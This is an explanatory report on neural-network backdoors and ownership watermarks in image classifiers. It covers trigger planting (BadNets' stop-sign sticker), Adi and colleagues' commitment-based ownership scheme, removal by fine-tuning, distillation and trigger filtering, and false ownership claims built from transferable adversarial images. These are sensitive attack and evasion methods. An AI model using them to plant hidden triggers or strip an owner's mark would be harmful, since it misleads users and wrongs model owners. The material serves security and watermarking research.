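# Neural network watermarking and backdoor defense as one removal problem

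## What backdoors and ownership watermarks are

A backdoor in a neural network is a behavior that someone plants during training and that appears only on secret inputs. The network works normally on all other inputs, so an ordinary accuracy test misses the backdoor. Security researchers study backdoors as attacks. For example, a dishonest supplier could sell a traffic-sign reader that fails whenever a certain sticker is in view. Other researchers use backdoors to identify copied networks. A company can train its network to give chosen wrong answers to a few secret inputs. If a suspicious copy turns up later, the company can show that it gives the same wrong answers. A backdoor used this way is called an ownership watermark, or mark for short.

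Researchers working on backdoor defense try to remove planted behaviors from networks, while those working on watermarking try to make them persist. Both groups need to know how hard it is to erase such a behavior without ruining the rest of the network.

### A classifier and its backdoor

The usual test bed is an image classifier. It takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, and the class with the highest probability is its answer. The answers depend on the network's weights, which often number in the millions. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights using a large collection of correctly labeled pictures. It tries to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get further from the correct ones. The developer then measures accuracy on pictures not used in training.

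*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) models the ground truth, meaning the correct labeling, as a function f that assigns to each input the label a human would choose. f may be undefined for some inputs. If the classes are animals and vehicles, a photograph of a truck has a correct label and an abstract pattern of swirls has none, but the classifier still outputs a label for the swirls. That label does not affect ordinary accuracy, so someone planting a backdoor or watermark can choose it.

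*A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) explains that a network often has more capacity than its task demands. Many different settings of the weights therefore do the task about equally well, and whoever trains the network can pick one that holds something extra.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, used that room for an attack. They imagined a user who lacks the hardware to train a network and hires someone else to do it. The user specifies the architecture, gets back the weights, and accepts them if accuracy on a private set of test images is high enough. A dishonest trainer wants the network to pass this check but fail on any input that carries a trigger. Because the user has fixed the architecture, the trainer can't simply add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first, so one set of weights has to do both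 jobs.

To plant a backdoor, the trainer stamps the trigger onto copies of some training images, gives the copies the label the attack calls for, and trains on the originals and copies together. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes such a trigger with a mask m and a pattern p. The mask is 1 on the pixels to overwrite and 0 elsewhere, so an image x becomes (1 − m)·x + m·p, pixel by pixel.

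In their first experiment, Gu and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits, using as the trigger a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, where clean images are always dark. They tried all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. The trigger failed on at most 0.09% of the images that carried it. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained without the backdoor, so a test on clean images alone could not have revealed the backdoor.

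In a second, more realistic task, they trained a detector of U.S. traffic signs to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever it bore a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. With a yellow square as the sticker, the detector classified about 90% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. They then put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

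Then they retrained the U.S. network to recognize Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A counterpart without the backdoor fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%. The backdoor had weakened but survived. The test was fairly mild because the retraining replaced only the last layers. It left the earlier layers unchanged, and the researchers had found groups of neurons there that fired only when the trigger was present.

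### Why owners mark their models

Training a good network takes data, hardware and skilled people, but copying the finished weights takes almost no resources. Adi and colleagues considered a vendor whose customers share or resell a model in breach of their license. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Heng and colleagues, 2025) adds leaks through malware and insiders. In its scenario, the thief slightly alters the copy and then runs it as their own service.

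At that point the owner may be able to reach the model only through a web address. This is black-box access, in which an examiner can only send inputs and read the final answers. White-box access also lets the examiner read the weights and watch the activity of individual neurons. A thief has little reason to grant white-box access, so a watermark that needs it is of limited use when the thief keeps the weights private.

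The early scheme of Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, needs white-box access. It writes a string of bits into the weights themselves. The owner picks one layer of the network and averages its weights across filters, which in their main experiment gave a list w of 576 numbers. The secret key is a matrix X of random numbers with one row for each bit. To read bit j, the owner multiplies each entry of w by the matching entry of row j and adds up the products:

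bit j = 1 if Σᵢ Xⱼᵢ wᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

On an unmarked network this gives noise (in one test about half the bits came out wrong). To make the bits come out right, the owner adds a term to the training loss:

E(w) = E₀(w) + λ E_R(w).

Here E₀ is the ordinary classification loss, E_R is large when the bits extracted with the key are wrong, and λ sets how much E_R counts. Training then adjusts the weights to both classify well and encode the message.

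Editing the weights of a finished network would be quicker, and Uchida and colleagues tried that too. By the time all the bits read correctly, the test error had risen from 8.04% to 10.57%. When they embedded a 256-bit mark during training instead, the error was 7.97%, so the mark caused no measurable increase. The mark was also hard to damage by accident. Every bit survived further training, and every bit survived deleting the smallest 65% of the layer's weights. Deleting 80% made two of the 256 bits wrong. Deliberately writing a second mark into the same layer did more damage, flipping 30.9% of the first mark's bits in a preliminary test.

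In 2018 two groups put the mark in the network's answers instead, where anyone who can query the model can check it. One group, Molloy, Zhang and colleagues at IBM (2018), tried three kinds of secret input and reported in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking* that remote checks identified their marked models every time. According to VentureBeat's *IBM's AI watermarking method protects models from theft and sabotage*, the secret inputs were training images with added content, images unrelated to the task, or images with added noise. The article also says that the check does not work on offline models and that the method does not protect against someone who reconstructs a model by querying it many times.

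The other group, Adi and colleagues, built a cryptographic ownership scheme on top of their mark. Their experiment is also a convenient running example.

The owner of a ten-class classifier might collect 100 abstract images, assign each a random label from the ten classes, and keep this list, called the trigger set, secret. Abstract images have no ground truth, so every assigned label counts as wrong. The owner then trains the network on its normal data mixed with the trigger images until it has memorized their labels. Adi and colleagues added two trigger images to each training batch.

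A network that was not trained on the 100 images should match about 10 of their random labels by chance, give or take 3 or so. A marked network should match nearly all of them. The share of labels matched is the trigger success rate. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Adi and colleagues measured a rate of 7% for a clean network and 100% for a marked one. The two networks were about equally accurate on ordinary test images, at 93.42% for the clean one and 93.81% for the marked one.

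In *BadNets*, a sticker triggers the planted answer on any stop sign, including one the network has never seen. The trigger set has no such general rule, because its 100 abstract images have no common pattern and their labels are drawn independently. The network therefore has to memorize them one by one, and someone who obtains 5 of the images learns nothing about the other 95.

Marks have uses besides proving ownership. Uchida and colleagues point out that an owner can put a different mark in each customer's copy to trace a leak to the customer. The owner of a dataset can also hide triggers with planted answers in the data and later test whether someone's model has learned those answers, which would suggest that the model trained on that data.

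### Two pairs of opponents

Adi and colleagues define a backdoor as a trigger set T paired with a function that assigns a wrong label to each input in T. A network contains the backdoor if it misclassifies at most a small share ε of ordinary inputs and gives the assigned label to all but at most a share ε of T. The definition applies regardless of who planted the backdoor or why.

Suppose a second company now runs the marked ten-class classifier on its servers. If the company copied the weights without paying, the 100 images are the owner's evidence, and trying to make the network forget them is an attempt to destroy that evidence. If the company paid for a clean network and the trainer secretly trained it on the images, they are an attack, and trying to remove them is sensible security work. The weights can be identical in both cases.

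Watermarking involves an owner and a thief, while a backdoor attack involves an attacker and a defender. This report uses the neutral term "planter" for the owner and the attacker, and "remover" for the thief and the defender. The planter is the wronged party in watermarking but the wrongdoer in a backdoor attack.

The two kinds of backdoor can differ in how much harm they do. Labeling a stop sign as a speed limit could kill someone, while labeling a pattern of swirls as an automobile will hurt nobody. This difference comes from the choice of trigger and label, which the method of planting does not limit. Ngo and colleagues describe the IBM team's first kind of mark as text added to an image, with a preassigned answer for images that carry the text. This is the stamped trigger of *BadNets*, used by a model's owner. Baum (2018), in *The Ubiquity of Machine Learning and its Challenges to Intellectual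 Property*, presents the mark he developed with Adi as drawing on adversarial techniques like BadNets.

### Removing and detecting

Three operations on networks recur in work on removal. All three have innocent uses, so a mark may have to survive them even when nobody is attacking it.

- **Fine-tuning** continues the training of an existing network on further data, usually to adapt it to a new task. Adi and colleagues distinguish four versions. The remover can update all the layers or only the last one, and can start from the existing last layer or reset it to random values first.
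- **Pruning** sets some of the weights to zero, normally the smallest, so that the network needs less memory and computation.
- **Distillation** trains a new network on the answers of an existing one, often to get a smaller network that does the same job. The person doing it needs no correct labels and no access to the old weights, only a supply of inputs and the old network's answers to them. If none of the 100 abstract images is among those inputs, nothing in the process directly teaches the new network their labels.

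Any of these can serve as removal, which means producing a model, or a system around it, that stays accurate and no longer shows the planted behavior. Setting every weight to zero would not count, because it would destroy the classifier in the running example along with the mark.

Removal is different from two kinds of detection. Detecting a backdoored model means deciding whether somebody has planted something in a network. The user in *BadNets* tries to do this with an accuracy check, which fails because it contains no triggers. Detecting a trigger input means deciding whether a particular input is meant to set off a planted answer. The operator of a stolen animal-and-vehicle classifier might do this fairly easily with the abstract images, which look nothing like what customers send. The operator could then filter them out and return a random label for each. The weights would still hold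 the mark, but the owner's queries would no longer detect it. This counts as removal because the definition includes the system around the model.

A remover can also skip detection, which is called oblivious removal. For example, a cautious company could fine-tune every network it acquires without checking whether any of them contains a backdoor or what would trigger it. Detecting a backdoor is not enough to remove it, because a buyer who knows for certain that a network has one still does not know which inputs trigger it or which weights to change.

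## How a backdoor becomes proof of ownership

Matching answers alone do not prove ownership. Anyone can send 100 abstract images to a stranger's classifier, record the labels it returns, and present the list as a secret trigger set. The classifier's answers will match the list perfectly even though nobody planted a backdoor.

*MeMark* (2026), which marks spiking neural networks (networks whose units exchange discrete pulses), measured how many bits such a cheat can match. Part of its mark is a string of 32 bits read from the network's outputs. Without changing the weights, the cheat raised the number of matching bits from 16, which is chance level, to all 32 by picking only pairs of outputs that already fitted the network's tendencies. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes the same freedom in a fingerprint for language models, where each bit depends on which of two answers the model gives.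 A claimant can declare that whichever answer the model gives is the correct one. Error-correcting codes don't prevent this, because the cheat leaves no errors for them to correct.

A claimant therefore has to show that the list existed before the suspect model did.

### Sealing the trigger set

Adi and colleagues use a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. To commit to a value x, the owner draws a random string r, computes Com(x, r) and publishes the result. The published value reveals nothing about x (the commitment is hiding), and the owner cannot later find a different x that fits it (the commitment is binding). To open the commitment, the owner reveals x and r, and anyone can check them against the published value.

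For the ten-class classifier with 100 triggers, the scheme runs as follows.

1. The owner samples 100 abstract images and draws a random label for each.
2. The owner makes 200 commitments, one for each image and one for each label. The images, labels and random strings are the secret marking key. The 200 commitments are the verification key.
3. The owner publishes the verification key somewhere that records the date, such as a blockchain.
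4. The owner trains the network on the ordinary data and the triggers together. This can start from scratch or from a finished network.
5. In a dispute, the owner gives the marking key to a judge. The judge checks that every label is wrong, that every commitment opens correctly, and that the suspect network gives the assigned label on all but a share ε of the triggers.

The date is essential, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* that most of the 16 ways of proving ownership they surveyed do not explicitly ask for a dated commitment. They also knew of no existing model that had one. If a thief plants a second mark in a stolen network and both sides hold dated commitments, the dates also settle who owns it, since the owner's commitment will be older.

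*Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) applies the same basic scheme to classifiers that represent each input as a very long vector. The owner generates all the triggers and labels from one secret key, and so only needs to publish a dated hash of that key (a short digest that commits the owner to the key without revealing it).

### Four requirements

Adi and colleagues set four security requirements. The last three are games that no efficient algorithm should win with more than a negligible probability.

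- Functionality preserved: the marked network is about as accurate as an unmarked one.
- Unremovability: the remover receives the marked network and the verification key, and may ask for the correct label of any input. The remover wins by producing a network that is about as accurate and fails verification.
- Unforgeability: a forger knows the verification key but not the marking key. The forger wins by producing a network and a marking key that together pass verification against the owner's published commitments.
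- Non-trivial ownership: a cheat fixes a key pair before seeing the network. The cheat wins if the network passes verification with that key.

They prove that the scheme meets all four if a secure commitment scheme and a "strong" backdoor exist and the set of meaningful inputs is enormous.

The first requirement follows from the definition of a backdoor, since a backdoored network is accurate outside the trigger set and 100 images are a tiny share of all possible inputs. Unforgeability depends on the commitments. A forger would have to open commitments that somebody else made, and the proof turns any successful forger into an algorithm that breaks the binding property. Non-trivial ownership also needs the commitments, because they stop a cheater from changing the key after seeing the network. It also needs an assumption about how networks respond to unfamiliar inputs, which is the weak point.

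### What "strong" assumes

Unremovability comes from using a strong backdoor. In addition to meeting the ordinary definition of a backdoor, a strong backdoor is persistent, and trigger sets drawn independently for it almost never overlap.

A watermark is persistent if removing it from the marked network is no faster than training a new network. More precisely, if an algorithm can, within time t, turn the marked network into an accurate one that labels the triggers correctly, then it must also be able to turn any other network into an accurate one within time t, even a network with random weights.

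The proof assumes that nobody can train an accurate network within time t, then supposes that some remover succeeds within that time. The remover has seen the verification key, so the proof replaces the key's commitments, one at a time, with commitments to unrelated triggers. Because commitments are hiding, no replacement noticeably changes the remover's chance of success, so the key doesn't help the remover. Persistence then implies that the remover's algorithm could also turn an arbitrary network into an accurate one within time t, which contradicts the assumption.

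In this argument, the commitments only ensure that publishing the verification key does not help someone remove the mark. The rest follows from assuming that the backdoor is hard to remove with less computation than training a new model would take, which makes the mark built from it just as hard to remove. The theorem gives no reason to think that any real backdoor meets this assumption, so Adi and colleagues rely on fine-tuning experiments for that.

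The transfer is also incomplete. With 100 triggers and ε = 10%, a remover wins the game if the model stops giving the planted label on 11 of them. Persistence only covers removers who restore correct answers on at least 90. The proof moves from one condition to the other without an argument, so a remover who eliminates the planted labels on 30 triggers would defeat the ownership claim without contradicting the persistence assumption. It is unclear how persistence applies to abstract images, which have no correct labels.

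The limit on the remover's time is also a choice. Adi and colleagues note that one could instead give the remover unlimited computing power and restrict their access to correct labels. Whether a mark counts as unremovable can depend on which of these resources is limited.

### Planting the mark

Any loss of accuracy is the easiest effect to measure. Besides CIFAR-10, Adi and colleagues tested the mark on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet (about a thousand classes and 1.3 million training images). The results were much the same on all three.

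| Dataset | Test accuracy, unmarked | Test accuracy, marked | Triggers matched, unmarked | Triggers matched, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.42% | 93.81% | 7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.01% | 73.67% | 1% | 100% |
| ImageNet | 66.64% | 66.51% | 0% | 100% |

The differences in accuracy are under half a percentage point and vary in direction. Planting the triggers in a finished network worked equally well at this stage, with accuracy of 93.65% on CIFAR-10 and 73.62% on CIFAR-100 and every trigger again matched. The unmarked networks matched about as many labels as expected by chance for 10, 100 and 1,000 classes.

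### How many triggers are enough

The proof of non-trivial ownership shows that a cheater's key should produce too many mismatches on average. But the requirement is about the probability that the key passes by chance, which depends on the number of triggers.

Let m be the number of triggers and L the number of classes, and suppose that each trigger matches by chance with probability 1/L, independently of the others. The number of matches S then averages m/L, while a successful claim needs S ≥ (1 − ε)m. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a sum of independent draws strays far above its average. Here it gives

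P[S ≥ (1 − ε)m] ≤ exp(−2m(1 − ε − 1/L)²).

To push this below 2⁻ⁿ, take logarithms and solve for m:

m ≥ n ln 2 / (2(1 − ε − 1/L)²).

With 10 classes, 10% tolerated mismatches and a target of 2⁻¹²⁸, the bracket is 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8. The numerator is 128 × 0.693 = 88.7 and the denominator is 2 × 0.64 = 1.28, which gives m ≥ 69.3, so 70 triggers are enough. Chernoff's inequality is sharper and lowers the figure to 51. A two-class network needs many more triggers because its chance of a match is one half, which shrinks the bracket to 0.4 and raises the figure from Hoeffding's inequality to 278.

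Adi and colleagues also invoke Hoeffding's inequality, but the bound they print is m > n ln 2 / (1/L + ε − 1), whose denominator is negative for any sensible setting. In the ten-class example the bound is −111 triggers, so even an empty trigger set would satisfy it. Reversing the sign is not enough, because the square and the factor of 2 are also missing. The bound would then be 111 for ten classes, more than enough, but 222 for two classes, less than Hoeffding's inequality requires.

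The 100 triggers in their experiments are more than enough under the corrected bound. With ten classes and ε = 10%, the false-claim probability is at most e⁻¹²⁸, or about 2⁻¹⁸⁴.

This argument depends on each label matching the network's answer with probability 1/L, which can be justified in two ways. Adi and colleagues assume that a network gives uniformly random answers to inputs that have no correct label. Alternatively, if someone draws each label uniformly at random and independently of the network, it matches with probability exactly 1/L however the network behaves, so the bound needs no assumption about networks. An honest owner draws labels this way, but a cheat has no reason to.

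### Proving ownership more than once

The judge has to see the triggers to check a claim. A thief who learns them can retrain the stolen network on the same images with other labels and erase the evidence, so each set of triggers is good for only one verification. This may not matter if a trusted court settles a single dispute, but it does if the owner expects several thieves or wants the public to be able to check the claim.

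The owner could plant several trigger sets and reveal one per dispute. But Hitaj and Mancini (2018), in *Have You Stolen My Model?*, point out that a network can hold only a limited number of backdoors.

Adi and colleagues sketch a way to verify ownership any number of times, using a zero-knowledge argument, which is a protocol that convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The owner would keep the envelopes sealed while showing that they contain images and labels, and that the suspect network gives those labels on all but a share ε of the images.

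The labels also have to be wrong. Otherwise the owner could seal ordinary photographs with their correct labels, which every good classifier would match. But a person has to see an image to judge whether its label is wrong, and a zero-knowledge argument keeps the image hidden.

The remedy is cut-and-choose. For a security level of n = 128, the owner seals 4n = 512 image-label pairs. The owner opens about half of them at random, and anyone can inspect those labels. If the owner slipped in k correctly labeled images, the probability that all of them escape inspection is only 2⁻ᵏ. So, except with negligible probability, at most 128 correctly labeled pairs remain among the roughly 256 unopened ones, and at least about half of the unopened pairs have wrong labels. The owner trains only these unopened pairs into the network.

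The owner computes the selection by hashing the commitments, so no live inspector has to choose it. The selection is unpredictable until the commitments are fixed, and anyone can recompute it later. However, the guarantee is looser. If mismatches make up a share ε of the 256 pairs, they could all fall on the 128 valid ones, so the tolerated error on the valid pairs doubles to 2ε.

Adi and colleagues leave open how to make the zero-knowledge argument efficient enough for practical use. Their protocol also requires the verifier to have the suspect network, because both parties must write its computation into the statement to be proved. If a thief only offers the network's answers through a web service, the verifier has no copy of it, and sending the triggers to the service would expose them.

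### Committing to inputs that already fool everyone

Cut-and-choose checks that the labels are wrong, but not that someone must have planted them, because ordinary networks also mislabel many inputs. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to make a network mislabel it. An adversarial example made for one network often transfers, meaning that it also fools others trained separately on similar data.

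Liu and colleagues used adversarial images to make a false claim of ownership. The cheat trains a network, makes 100 adversarial images for it, and commits to the images along with the wrong labels the network gives them. When a competitor later releases its own network, the cheat opens the commitments. They open correctly, they predate the competitor's network, and that network gives the same wrong labels, even though the cheat never needed access to it.

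To make the images transfer better, they trained ten more networks and searched for alterations that fooled all of them. The search took 100 small steps, each moving the pixels in the direction that most increased the networks' combined loss, and capped the total change to any pixel at 16 units of brightness. On CIFAR-10, the search took about 14 minutes, and training each extra network took another 18 minutes.

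In the hardest CIFAR-10 test, the cheat and the competitor used different architectures and shared no training data. The competitor's innocent network matched 94.3% of the cheat's triggers. Liu and colleagues compared this with three possible thresholds for Adi and colleagues' scheme. The lowest, 10%, was the best score of any clean network on an honest trigger set. The middle one, 29%, was the average of clean and derived networks. The highest, 48%, was the worst score of any network derived from the marked one. The false claim passed all three, and it would also have passed the 90% requirement in the worked example, where the calculated probability of a false claim was 2⁻¹⁸⁴.

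A 90% threshold would have stopped some of the other attacks. The hardest case on a ten-class subset of ImageNet reached 72.6%, and the attack on Rekognition, Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, reached 68.4%. Both still exceeded the highest thresholds tested (32% and 59%). Raising the threshold makes a false claim harder, but it also reduces the number of triggers a real thief has to spoil.

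The cheat needs training data similar to the competitor's, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge may protect models trained on rare or private data. But the cheat's own network can be fairly poor. A network with 75% accuracy could still make triggers that beat the 29% threshold on a competitor's network with 86.3% accuracy.

The attack exploits a gap in the proof of non-trivial ownership. For triggers that have a correct label, the proof relies on the network's accuracy, because a network that is rarely wrong will rarely give the wrong labels the cheater chose. But accuracy is an average over all inputs, and the cheater selects inputs on which networks fail.

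For triggers without a correct label, the proof assumes that networks answer at random, but real networks do not. Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ChainMarks*, fed ten million images of random noise to a CIFAR-10 network, which put 99.62% of them in one class and never used five of the ten classes. A cheat could exploit this without any adversarial search by committing to 100 noise images that all carry the same label. If the competitor's network is similarly skewed, the cheat has about a one in ten chance of picking its dominant class, in which case nearly all 100 labels will match.

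Newer work still makes this assumption. *DeepTracer* (2025) calculates the chance that a user's own test samples would falsely trigger its mark, and finds it negligible with 10 classes, 2,000 samples and a 20% threshold. The calculation uses a binomial formula that gives each sample a 1/10 chance. The formula is correct for random samples, but the user may construct the samples in any way, and the result does not apply to someone who searches for samples that trigger the mark.

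Some schemes plant no mark and instead identify a model by responses it already gives. *FIT-Print* (2025) found that existing schemes of this type are also vulnerable to a developer who registers transferable test inputs in advance.

### Replies to the false claim

One response is to require the owner to prove, with verifiable computation, that they followed the procedure. Liu and colleagues explain that this fails for watermarks because the proof can cover the training but not the choice of images, which happens before any computation begins. A cheater can therefore choose adversarial images and still produce a valid proof.

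A judge can better test an ownership claim by training several clean networks and running the trigger set on them. If the set is honest and has random labels, these networks should match about 10% of the labels when there are ten classes. They should match most of the labels in a forged set, because the attack relies on fooling networks in general. If every clean network would be classified as stolen, the judge rejects the claim.

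This test needs dated commitments, because without them a cheat can query the competitor's network and build triggers that work only on that network. Even with dated commitments, a cheat might copy the judge's networks through repeated disputes and design triggers that don't work on them, so Liu and colleagues recommend limiting disputes or making them expensive. Cut-and-choose could help, since a judge could run the test on the opened half of the pairs and leave the rest sealed.

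The competitor can also harden its own network by training it on adversarial examples. In a test on CIFAR-10, this reduced false matches from 94.3% to 32.5%, still above the 29% threshold. It also reduced accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long. It is odd to ask an innocent party to accept lower accuracy and slower training.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that the judge could generate the trigger set. If the owner supplies the images and the judge only the labels, the owner should commit to the images before seeing the labels, because a cheat who knows the labels can search for images that produce them. Even in the hardest CIFAR-10 test, adversarial images aimed at a prescribed label matched it 69.3% of the time. If the judge instead draws the labels at random after the owner has committed to the images, each label matches an independent network's output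 with probability exactly 1/L, however the cheat chose the images. The bound of 70 triggers then holds without any assumption about networks.

Such a rule also limits the damage from bulk registration. *MeMark* warns that someone who registers many keys raises the chance that one of them will match by accident. If each key has a 2⁻¹²⁸ probability of matching, the chance that any of a million keys matches is still below 2⁻¹⁰⁸. The drawback is that every owner has to involve a judge before releasing each model, although few will ever have a dispute.

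Choi and colleagues try to get the same effect without a judge. In their scheme, the owner hashes a secret key repeatedly and formats each result as an input image, which serves as a noise trigger. Each trigger after the first is therefore the hash of the one before it. The labels come from the owner's digital signature, written as a number with one digit per trigger (in base 10 for ten classes). A cheat who adjusts one image to produce a desired label breaks the chain, and a gradient-based search cannot work backward through a hash function. In their tests, an attack that optimized fake triggers defeated four other schemes, including that of Adi and colleagues, but failed against this one. The owner can also reveal the triggers 20 at a time, starting with the last ones computed, because these don't expose the earlier ones, which can be kept for later disputes.

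The chain blocks the route that Liu and colleagues took, but the threshold for establishing ownership is a problem. Choi and colleagues conclude that 14 matches out of 100 establish ownership of a ten-class network, with a false-claim probability below 10⁻⁷. They model the number of accidental matches as a bell curve with an average of 10, and their reported probabilities imply a standard deviation of only about 0.5.

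That spread is too narrow. If a network puts almost all noise in one class, the number of matches is roughly the number of times that class's digit appears in the signature. In a random 100-digit signature, this count averages 10 with a standard deviation of 3 and reaches 14 about 12% of the time, so roughly one stranger in eight could claim the network by luck. Choi and colleagues allow the signature to be a hash of the owner's name, so a cheat who knew that class could find a version of a name that worked in about eight attempts.

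A false-claim probability of 10⁻⁷ actually requires 29 matches out of 100. The scheme could meet this threshold on CIFAR-10, where its marks still matched 67% of the time on average after attacks. Elsewhere, Choi and colleagues propose accepting 14 matches out of the first 20 triggers. This is far stricter, since a random signature would reach that threshold about twice in ten billion tries. The hash chain is a reasonable idea, but it needs a threshold calculated from the randomness of the labels.

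### Triggers that nobody planted

None of these replies works by examining the network to decide whether someone planted the behavior. That may be impossible without further assumptions. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues as much for the related task of finding tampered examples in training data.

In one demonstration, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet. The pictures looked fairly plausible and kept their correct labels. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed the network toward "cat". In another demonstration, they left the training data unchanged. Adding a tennis ball to an image was enough to make an ordinary ImageNet network answer "tennis ball". Both objects let someone control the network's answer, although the hat is a planted trigger and the tennis ball is a natural feature.

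These demonstrations support the argument but are not a formal impossibility proof. Evidence from finished networks also supports it. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched networks trained on clean data by standard methods, including some downloaded from public collections, and found small patches that change a network's answer much as the planted sticker in *BadNets* does.

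A defender therefore has to assume something about what a backdoor looks like. According to Khaddaj and colleagues, some defenses assume that tampered examples stand apart from clean ones in the network's internal representation, and others assume that the trigger is small. An attacker who knows the assumption can violate it, as the hat violates the assumption about size. Khaddaj and colleagues propose treating the strongest feature in the training data as the backdoor. They define g(k) as the network's average output on examples with a given feature when k training examples contain it. The feature's strength is g(k + 1) − g(k), the effect of adding one more training example with that feature. They reason that a natural feature stronger than the planted trigger would itself make a better backdoor, so a defense would have no reason to single out the planted one. The method has little to detect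 in a trigger set of unrelated abstract images, because the images share no feature.

A judge in an ownership dispute can compare the network's outputs with a record of the trigger images and their assigned labels, so the judge does not have to recognize a planted trigger by its effect on the network. If the images were fixed before the labels were drawn at random, no natural feature can plausibly explain why the outputs match 90 of 100 labels. A defender who inspects a purchased network has no such record.

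*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) notes that anyone may be able to exploit a natural adversarial example, while exploiting the backdoors it plants requires a secret key. A claimant who only produces inputs that fool the network has not shown that they hold such a key, since a stranger could have found the same inputs by searching.

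## Where the two removal tasks match and where they differ

A thief with a stolen network and a defender with a purchased one start from much the same position. Each has a network that may contain a planted behavior, doesn't know the triggers, and wants to spend less than a new network would cost. Aiken, Kim and Woo (2020), in *Neural Network Laundering*, used this similarity to build a watermark-removal tool around an existing backdoor defense. But reusing a defense this way doesn't establish when a result about one task applies to the other, which requires stating both tasks in the same terms.

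### One notation for both tasks

Let P be a planter's method, which produces a network M and a secret trigger set T with assigned labels. Let R be a remover's method, which takes M and whatever data the remover has, and produces a network M′ using at most t hours of computing. Training an equally good network from scratch takes more than t hours.

R beats P if, in at least 95% of runs, M′ meets both of these conditions:

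acc(M′) ≥ acc(M) − δ and s(M′, T) < θ.

Here acc is accuracy on ordinary inputs and s is the trigger success rate. The remover accepts an accuracy loss of up to δ, and the planted behavior counts as surviving if s is at least θ. P withstands R if R doesn't beat P.

The marked CIFAR-10 network in the running example had an accuracy of 93.81%. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) allows a loss of five percentage points, so M′ would need an accuracy of at least 88.81%. If the judge requires 90 matches out of 100 (θ = 0.9), the remover has to leave 89 or fewer.

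Without the limit on t, the remover could ignore M and train a new network. Adi and colleagues include such a limit in their definition of persistence. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) likewise consider a backdoor removal method useful only if it uses fewer resources than learning from scratch.

### What success on one side rules out

The following argument is not taken from a paper. It uses only the definitions above.

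If a defender finds one method R that beats every planter within t hours, a thief could use R to remove any owner's mark in that time. If an owner instead finds a method P that withstands every remover for t hours, an attacker could use P to plant a backdoor that no defense can remove in that time.

Both implications mean that "some R beats every P" and "some P withstands every R" can't both be true, since running that R against that P would have to both succeed and fail.

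The remover's data and the values of t, δ and θ must be the same on both sides. The range of planters also matters, because a defense that works only for certain classification tasks rules out unremovable marks only for those tasks.

### When neither side has a method that always works

An unremovable mark has to withstand every remover. Even if no remover beats every planter, such a mark may not exist, because each remover might fail against a different planter.

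Lukas and colleagues' tests contain a real example. They compared 11 watermarking schemes, including one by the IBM team that adds secret noise to images and one by Jia and colleagues that ties the network's internal response to triggers to its response to ordinary images. They attacked both with retraining, a form of distillation, and with transfer learning, which does the same but starts from a network already trained on another task. On ImageNet the results were:

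| Mark | Retraining | Transfer learning |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's noise mark | Removed | Survived |
| Jia's mark | Survived | Removed |

Each attack removes only the mark that the other leaves in place. Similarly, across all 11 schemes on ImageNet, at least one attack removed each mark, but no single attack removed them all. Lukas and colleagues then combined transfer learning with label smoothing, which trains the network toward less confident answers, and removed all 11. This result does not establish whether future marks could also be removed.

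It matters whether a remover learns the scheme before choosing a removal method, because removers differ in what they know. Adi and colleagues assume that a thief knows the marking algorithm and lacks only the secret triggers, so the thief can choose a method that works against that particular scheme. A defender usually doesn't know what, if anything, an attacker planted, and so needs a cleaning method that works against any backdoor the attacker might have used.

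In the two-by-two table, a thief who knows the scheme can always remove the mark. But if a defender commits to one of the two attacks as a cleaning method, an attacker who knows which one can always plant a backdoor that survives it. The same planting methods can therefore be too weak for owners and too strong for defenders. If the owner instead picks one of the two marks at random and keeps the choice secret, a thief who can run only one attack has a one in two chance of removing the mark. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) removes the mismatch between owners and defenders by analyzing a game in which both sides can randomize in this way.

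Reports that a removal tool failed usually show only that the tested tool failed, not that every tool would. *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (2025) describes protecting an owner's mark by scrambling the weights, which entangles the mark with the network's ordinary function. One backdoor-removal tool reduced the network's accuracy to 0.12%, about chance for ImageNet's thousand classes. Another reduced it to 0.08% and still left 99.9% of the mark's bits readable. These tools clearly fail against this scheme, but a thief who knows about the scrambling could design another tool for it.

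### How much has to survive

Suppose a remover attacks the ten-class classifier and it still gives the planted label on 30 of the 100 triggers. If the owner drew the labels at random, the probability that an unrelated network would match at least 30 is

Σₖ₌₃₀¹⁰⁰ C(100, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁸,

or about 2 in 100 million. The owner still has strong evidence. A judge who demands 90 matches would reject it, but that rule is much stricter than the statistics require. A judge who had set the threshold at 29 in advance would accept the claim.

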